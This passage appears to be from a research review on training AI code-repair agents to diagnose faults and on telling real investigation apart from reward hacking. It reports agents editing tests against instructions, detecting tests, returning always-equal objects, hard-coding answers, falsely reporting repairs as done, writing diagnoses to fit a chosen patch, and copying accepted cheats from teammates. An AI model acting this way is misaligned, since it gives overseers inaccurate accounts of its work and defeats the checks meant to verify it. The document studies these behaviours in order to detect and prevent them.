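| Standard GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

In a separate experiment without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8 percent of the DeepSWE tasks using the same kind of search with the verifier's feedback. It solved 53.1 percent when it could see only whether each attempt had passed.

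In SPROUT, the model diagnoses its own failed attempt using information from hidden tests that an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. A corrected turn might run a missing check, but it might equally fix an installation error or a badly written patch. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained model investigated more before its first edit, so the results only suggest that this training encourages diagnosis before repair.

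Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, turn a model's diagnoses of its own errors into penalties for particular steps. The model lists the errors in a finished attempt, with the step and an exact quotation for each, and a program rejects any entry whose quotation doesn't match. The researchers then compare successful and failed attempts at the same tasks to estimate how strongly each kind of error is associated with failure. That estimate sets the price of the error:

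penalty = λ × min(1, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here x is the number of errors of one kind per step, w sets how heavily that kind of error is penalized, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The training method divides the penalty among the steps where the errors occurred. The model gets no reward or penalty for the text of its diagnosis, which removes a direct incentive to report fewer errors.

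The tasks were household chores in a text simulation, online shopping and questions that required a search. A 4-billion-parameter model completed 91.0 percent of the household tasks, compared with 71.6 percent after GRPO from the same starting point. It did slightly worse than GRPO on the much shorter search tasks, at 43.8 percent compared with 45.7 percent. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons changed more than one factor.

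A developer could apply the method to repair by treating "edited before checking the cause" as a kind of error. The penalty for this error would depend on the quality of the tests. If the hidden tests accept the guard on the checkout page, attempts that skip the backup lookup succeed as often as the others, so the error carries no penalty.

### Rewards for choosing informative checks

The information-gain experiments involve answering questions or talking to users, so they too are only suggestive evidence about software repair. Their results depend partly on which model's probabilities are used. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes an earlier method that measures the change in the trained model's own probability of the right answer. CIGPO uses a frozen copy of a model, which keeps the way of measuring constant during training.

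A reward for diagnosis also has to account for useless checks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to ask a user for details. Asking nothing gives a reward of 0, and an unnecessary question tends to give a negative reward because it distracts the model without narrowing down what the user wants. A similar reward for software agents would give no credit for opening irrelevant files.

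*InfoPO* (2026) proves that an agent needs a minimum total information gain to succeed at a task, but an agent can meet that minimum and still reach the wrong conclusion. In Cloud-OpsBench, for example, Qwen3-14B often collected complete evidence and named the wrong cause.

The probability of a cause is also harder to measure than that of a short answer. An agent could describe the checkout fault correctly in many ways, so the model's probability for any one sentence would be tiny. Having the agent choose the cause from a fixed list, as in Cloud-OpsBench, would avoid this problem, but the list would give the agent hints.

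Medical researchers have trained models on a closely related decision, whether to order another test or commit to a diagnosis. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), one model generates plausible examination results from patient records, and another learns by choosing examinations and then naming the disease. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two agents, one that produces a hypothesis and a confidence level, and another that uses both to decide whether to request a test or commit to a diagnosis.

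*TrustMed-RL* (2026) offers the agent 21 physical examinations, 42 diagnostic tests and eight specialist departments. It assesses whether the agent diagnoses correctly, gathers enough evidence, and hands the case to a person when it should. An operations agent could learn to call an engineer in the same way. All three medical systems stop at a diagnosis or a referral, so they don't show whether better test selection leads to better treatment.

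*A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses records of past investigations to train a separate policy that suggests what an operations agent should examine next. This guides the investigation without retraining the language model.

### How trainers can obtain true causes

Grading a diagnosis requires knowing the true cause, and the most direct way to know it is to plant the fault. Kwok and colleagues start with a working data pipeline, apply one of 21 kinds of fault, run the pipeline again and record what goes wrong. They use the record of the change to identify the cause, and the links between tables and code to trace its path to the symptom. They keep a task only if the symptom is reproducible, a reference solver can find the cause and the path isn't trivial.

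Clark and colleagues' SREGym already plants faults in live systems and grades agents' diagnoses, so trainers could use those grades as rewards. They would then need to test the agents on different problems.

Trainers can also collect real faults. Kwok and colleagues search public projects for code changes that removed a symptom. The developers' change is an imperfect label for the cause, though, because it shows where they repaired the program, and a different repair might have been just as good.

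Some planted faults produce an error that gives away the cause. In the tests of seven commercial models, all 75 correct answers that lacked enough evidence came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message. On tasks where the data was silently wrong, all 105 correct answers had enough evidence. Silent faults may therefore be better for teaching agents to investigate, because the agent can't copy the answer from an error message.

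An agent might also learn the trainers' short list of fault types instead of how to investigate. To reduce this risk, Yang and colleagues reserved 15 of their 26 fault types for testing. Planted faults also differ from real ones in how often each type occurs. Each DataTrace task contains only one fault, whereas a real outage can have several interacting causes.

Planting faults would also let trainers create pairs of tasks with the same report but different causes. In one copy of the online shop, the catalogue would allow unpriced products, so the guard would be the right repair. In the other, the migration script would be erasing prices, and the hidden tests would check that the product priced at 12,50 still costs 12,50. An agent that looked up the old price could solve both tasks, while one that always added the guard would solve only the first. An ordinary outcome reward would therefore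 favour investigation without anyone having to grade the diagnosis.

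## How can real investigation be told from reward hacking?

A patch that passes the tests but leaves the cause in place may be an honest mistake or an exploit, and often the patch alone doesn't show which. If training rewards diagnosis, an agent can also learn to produce the signs of an investigation without investigating. Hidden tests, recorded predictions and handing the diagnosis to another agent all help detect this. Pairs of cases that look the same at first but have different causes are the hardest check to pass by guessing. None of these checks shows what an agent intended.

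### How often do wrong patches pass?

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, an average of 7.8 percent of these patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found differences in 29.6 percent of the passing patches. A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. The researchers checked 77 such patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong, 4 were correct and 51 were uncertain. They estimate from these results that about 11 percent of all passing patches are wrong.

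One of the wrong patches resembles the guard on the checkout page. In SymPy, a mathematics library, creating a point with real coordinates while automatic evaluation was switched off produced an error saying the coordinates were imaginary. The function used to detect an imaginary part gave a misleading result in that mode. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but meant SymPy would also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

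Later work suggests a higher rate. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.8 percent of them, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. Language models wrote the new tests, so some may reject valid patches, although the researchers loosened tests that depended too closely on the developers' fix.

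In one Django task, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django patch that changed how a function formats text but missed a related change in the code that processes web addresses. The patch passed because the tests never ran that code.

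The estimate mentioned earlier, that maintainers would reject about half of passing AI patches, comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI models. They accepted only 68 percent of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged, and the estimate is adjusted for this. Some rejections were for poor style, so the estimate doesn't measure how often the models misdiagnosed the fault.

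Wrong patches do more harm when developers train on them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873 passing runs from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. In 19.4 percent of the runs, the patch and the reference fix gave different results on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A model reviewer judged 60 patches to be wrong, or 6.9 percent of the total. Two other model reviews largely supported these judgments, but no person checked them.

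Those 60 patches include likely mistakes and clear exploits. One patch dropped security checks from a login service, which could be a mistake. Another detected the random numbers the test would generate and returned answers from a prepared table. Both had passed their tests, so they were included in the training data as good examples.

### Telling a mistake from an exploit

Researchers usually can't observe intent, so they define an exploit by what the agent did and what its instructions allowed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) counted code as cheating if it named particular inputs from the visible tests, broke the rules by altering a value to pass a test, or changed the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* likewise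 applies the word "cheating" to actions outside a task's rules, without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

The guard on the checkout page is a mistake by Vaid's definition, but other cases are less clear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that shaped its code around the setup of a visible test in Carbon, a date library. Developers also use tests to learn what a program should do, so the agent's approach is suspicious only if its code would fail in other situations.

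*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made exploits easier to identify by altering tests so that they contradicted the task description. For example, a test might expect 3 where the description implies 2. A correct solution fails such a test, so an agent can pass only by departing from the description or tampering with the tests. The instructions told agents to stop and explain any conflict they found.

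GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks from SWE-bench Verified with one altered value, but 2.9 percent of short programming problems altered in the same way. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that would compare as equal to anything. These models are now old. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under one prompt and 1 percent under the strictest.

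Even an impossible test can't always show whether an agent cheated or made a mistake. One task asked agents to stop using Django's outdated names for some database settings, but the altered test required the value under the old name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and cited "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The benchmark counts the run as cheating either way, so its cheating rates may include some honest mistakes.

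Another approach is to plant a shortcut and watch whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) hides the solution or the scoring tests where an agent can find them, and records any access. Each detection is certain, but an agent may cheat in ways nobody planned for, so the measured rate is a lower bound on cheating. Models also cheat in different ways. In the machine-learning tasks of *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly wrote training examples based on test questions they had failed, while GPT models more often repeated a run with different random seeds and kept the best score.

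Asking another model to judge a run is less reliable. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on faults in live applications and had four models judge the same 2,272 runs for reward hacking. Claude Opus 5 judged 85.0 percent of the runs honest, while GPT-6 Astra judged 31.7 percent honest. The judges agreed more on which runs were more suspicious than on how suspicious a run had to be to count as reward hacking, so one judge's reward-hacking rate means little by itself.

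The trajectory can sometimes settle the question. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues had an outside process restore a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent wrongly reported that it had resolved the fault. Before each of these reports, it had tested a write to the database, which succeeded because the fault had not yet returned. The false reports came from relying too much on one successful test rather than from lying.

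An agent's own account is weaker evidence. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat in cybersecurity tests, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts. In December 2026, AISI reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what AI models are doing.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

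An agent may also find an exploit in another agent's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna, using short problems from ImpossibleBench. Each problem had one faulty test. Agents were not allowed to write code for particular test inputs, and they had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted, marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. Both groups used the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

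Catching a cheat only partly stopped later agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the record may show agents a method that works. Changing the label changed agents' behavior, which supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

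Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and labelled nothing as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

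Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show how cheating spreads more clearly than how often it starts.

These results suggest that reading more does not always help repair agents. An agent that looks at how others fixed similar faults, as a careful engineer would, may pick up an exploit, particularly if the records show that the exploit passed.

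### Ways to game a reward for diagnosis

Agents can exploit a reward for investigating, too. In the BIRD-RL experiment, agents given an extra reward for naming bugs repaired slightly fewer problems, and the researchers attributed this to reward hacking. But none of the studies described here measured how often such rewards lead to the behaviours below.

The simplest form of reward hacking is needless reading. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 0.01 for each file an agent opens. Opening thirty irrelevant files would then earn 0.3, as much as a correct diagnosis in the previous section's example. Deducting reward for irrelevant files reduces this incentive, but reading relevant files doesn't rule out cheating later in the run. *BenchShield* (2026) reports that agents do legitimate work before they exploit a flaw in a test.

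An agent can also write a reproduction script that tests nothing, such as one that always reports an error and so appears to reproduce any bug. Trainers can reject such scripts by requiring each script to fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' fix, but a test can meet this requirement and still be a poor guide to whether a patch is correct.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' tests tell right patches from wrong ones, using 619 bugs and 82,579 patches already known to be right or wrong. The best of 12 agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests that distinguished the faulty code from the developers' fix for 59.3 percent of the bugs. Its tests also accepted every right patch and rejected every wrong one for only 9.2 percent of the bugs. That standard is strict, since the average bug had about 133 patches and a single error meant failure. But on average,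 its tests still accepted only half of the right patches.

One bug stopped the web server Caddy from starting when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. But the test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error for an empty list, which the bug report never mentioned. It accepted about a third of the wrong patches and rejected about half of the right ones. Nothing suggests that the agent was gaming a reward. A trainer who ran the test only on the faulty code and the developers' fix couldn't tell an honest but weak test from one written to collect the reward.

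Finally, an agent can choose a patch first and then write a diagnosis to fit it. After adding the guard to the checkout page, it might write, "The root cause is that the basket function does not handle products without a price." This explanation matches both the patch and the crash, so a judge who saw only the crash, the patch and the explanation would probably approve it, much as a monitoring model in ImpossibleBench accepted the claim about backward compatibility.

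### Hidden tests

An agent can't easily write code for a particular test if it can't see the test. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored most of the lost performance. Read-only access stopped agents from tampering with the tests, but they could still write code that recognised them.

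Hidden tests for live systems can check whether a repair lasts. After the agent finishes, Fu and colleagues send fresh traffic to the service, then restart it or trigger the fault again. In 782 failed runs, the change was working when the agent declared the job done but didn't last. These checks also reject shortcuts such as emptying a queue or switching off the traffic.

How well hidden tests work depends partly on how capable the agent is. Rajan showed two models the tests and part of the real fix, and asked them to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the real fix for 22.4 percent of 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8 percent.

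Adding tests can cause graders to reject correct fixes. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9 percent of the tests that a model wrote to block incorrect patches also failed on the correct fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that even developers' tests can be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change.

A hidden test can't show why a patch passed or failed. On the checkout page, a test that the product priced at 12,50 still costs 12,50 would reject the guard whether the agent had misunderstood the fault or knowingly hid it. An agent could also pass the test with a lucky guess.

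### Predictions recorded before the experiment

A harness can prompt an agent to write down what it expects before running a check, and withhold the result until it does. Vaid followed a similar rule as a researcher, saving a dated protocol before each experiment with a predicted range of results for each hypothesis. Such a record makes it harder for the agent to claim afterwards that it expected a surprising result.

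To prevent easy predictions from earning credit, trainers can reward only those that separate the possible causes. One measure uses the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule:

value of a prediction = log₂ (probability if the agent's diagnosis is right / probability if the alternative is right)

The prediction "The page will crash if the price is empty" is certain to come true under both explanations of the checkout fault, so its value is log₂ 1 = 0. The prediction "Last week's backup contains a price for this product" might have a probability of 0.95 if something is erasing prices and 0.05 if the product never had one, so its value is log₂ (0.95/0.05), or about 4.2 bits. An agent should earn this credit only if the prediction comes true.

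The agent shouldn't set these probabilities itself, because it could exaggerate them. If trainers planted the fault, they can estimate the probabilities by running the same check on copies of the system where the fault has different causes. They also need to search the trajectory for signs that the agent had already seen the answer, since predicting a known result is easy.

A successful prediction can't rule out a cause that nobody considered. The backup would also contain the old price if staff had deleted the prices by hand, so finding it there wouldn't show that the migration script was responsible. The record also can't rule out that the agent had already chosen a patch. But if the agent makes the same edit whether the prediction succeeds or fails, the check probably didn't affect its decision.

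### Handing the diagnosis to a second agent

A diagnosis should help someone else repair the fault. To test this, researchers can give a second agent the bug report, the code and the first agent's diagnosis, but not its patch. They can compare the results with attempts in which the second agent receives no diagnosis:

usefulness of the diagnosis = repair rate with it − repair rate without it

Comparing repair rates with and without the explanation, as the DistDebug-Bench pilot also did, matters because a strong agent may find the fault without it. An explanation padded with irrelevant files would add little to the repair rate, even if it looked thorough.

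The first agent could defeat the check by describing its patch instead of the cause. For example, if it wrote "The basket function must count an empty price as zero," a second agent following that instruction would write the same guard. Researchers should ask for the cause and the evidence, and use hidden tests that the guard would fail. Withholding the first agent's code may also limit the spread of exploits. When Vaid gave new agents only the notes of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 39 percent cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent when the earlier agents had seen no cheat.

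A failed repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. Fu and colleagues cite the R2Act study, in which 39.5 to 62.0 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents still led to an invalid recovery action. The check also can't show when the first agent worked out the cause, because a correct explanation written after the patch would help the second agent just as much as one written before it.

### Pairs of cases with different causes

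An agent can score well on ordinary cases by learning which causes are common. In a hypothetical benchmark where configuration errors cause 60 percent of the faults, an agent that always blames configuration would score 60 percent without investigating anything.

Suppose the researchers build each fault in two versions. Both begin with the same alert that the online shop can't reach its payment service. In one version, someone has entered the wrong port number in the shop's configuration. In the other, the configuration is correct, but a code error makes the payment service listen on the wrong port. The agent investigates each version in a separate session and earns credit only if it names the right cause in both. An agent that always names configuration as the cause is right about the first version but wrong about the second, so it never earns credit.

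Guessing at random doesn't help much. If an agent ignores the evidence and blames configuration with probability q, its chance of getting both versions right is:

q × (1 − q)

This peaks at 25 percent, when q is one half. The table compares three agents, assuming the result of one session doesn't affect the other.

| Agent | Ordinary cases right | Both members of a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Always blames configuration | 60% | 0% |
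| Blames configuration at random 60% of the time | 52% | 24% |
| Investigates, and is right 80% of the time whatever the cause | 80% | 64% |

The first and third agents differ by 20 points on ordinary cases and 64 points on pairs. The same method can test repairs, as with the two copies of the online shop in the previous section.

ImpossibleBench comes close to this design because each altered task has an original with the same description and starting code. An agent should solve the original but report the conflict between the test and the description in the altered version. However, the two versions differ in whether the test is correct, not in what caused a fault, and Zhong and colleagues report results for each set separately instead of counting the pairs in which an agent handled both versions correctly.

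Pairs test investigation well only if they are built carefully. If the planted code error leaves a file with a newer date, an agent could learn to check the date and ignore the ports. Researchers can reduce this risk by making a harmless change to the same file in the other version. They also need to ensure that the agent can reach the evidence that separates the two causes, because otherwise it would have to guess. They could test diagnosis more fully by combining pairs with evidence graphs like those in Cloud-OpsBench, which would show whether the agent had found the deciding fact.

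If an agent gets both cases in a pair right, its answer depends on the cause. But it may not recognise a cause outside the pair, and its written explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. The score also doesn't predict everyday accuracy, because rare causes appear in the pairs as often as common ones. A responder with little time and no access to the payment service would be right to suspect the configuration first.
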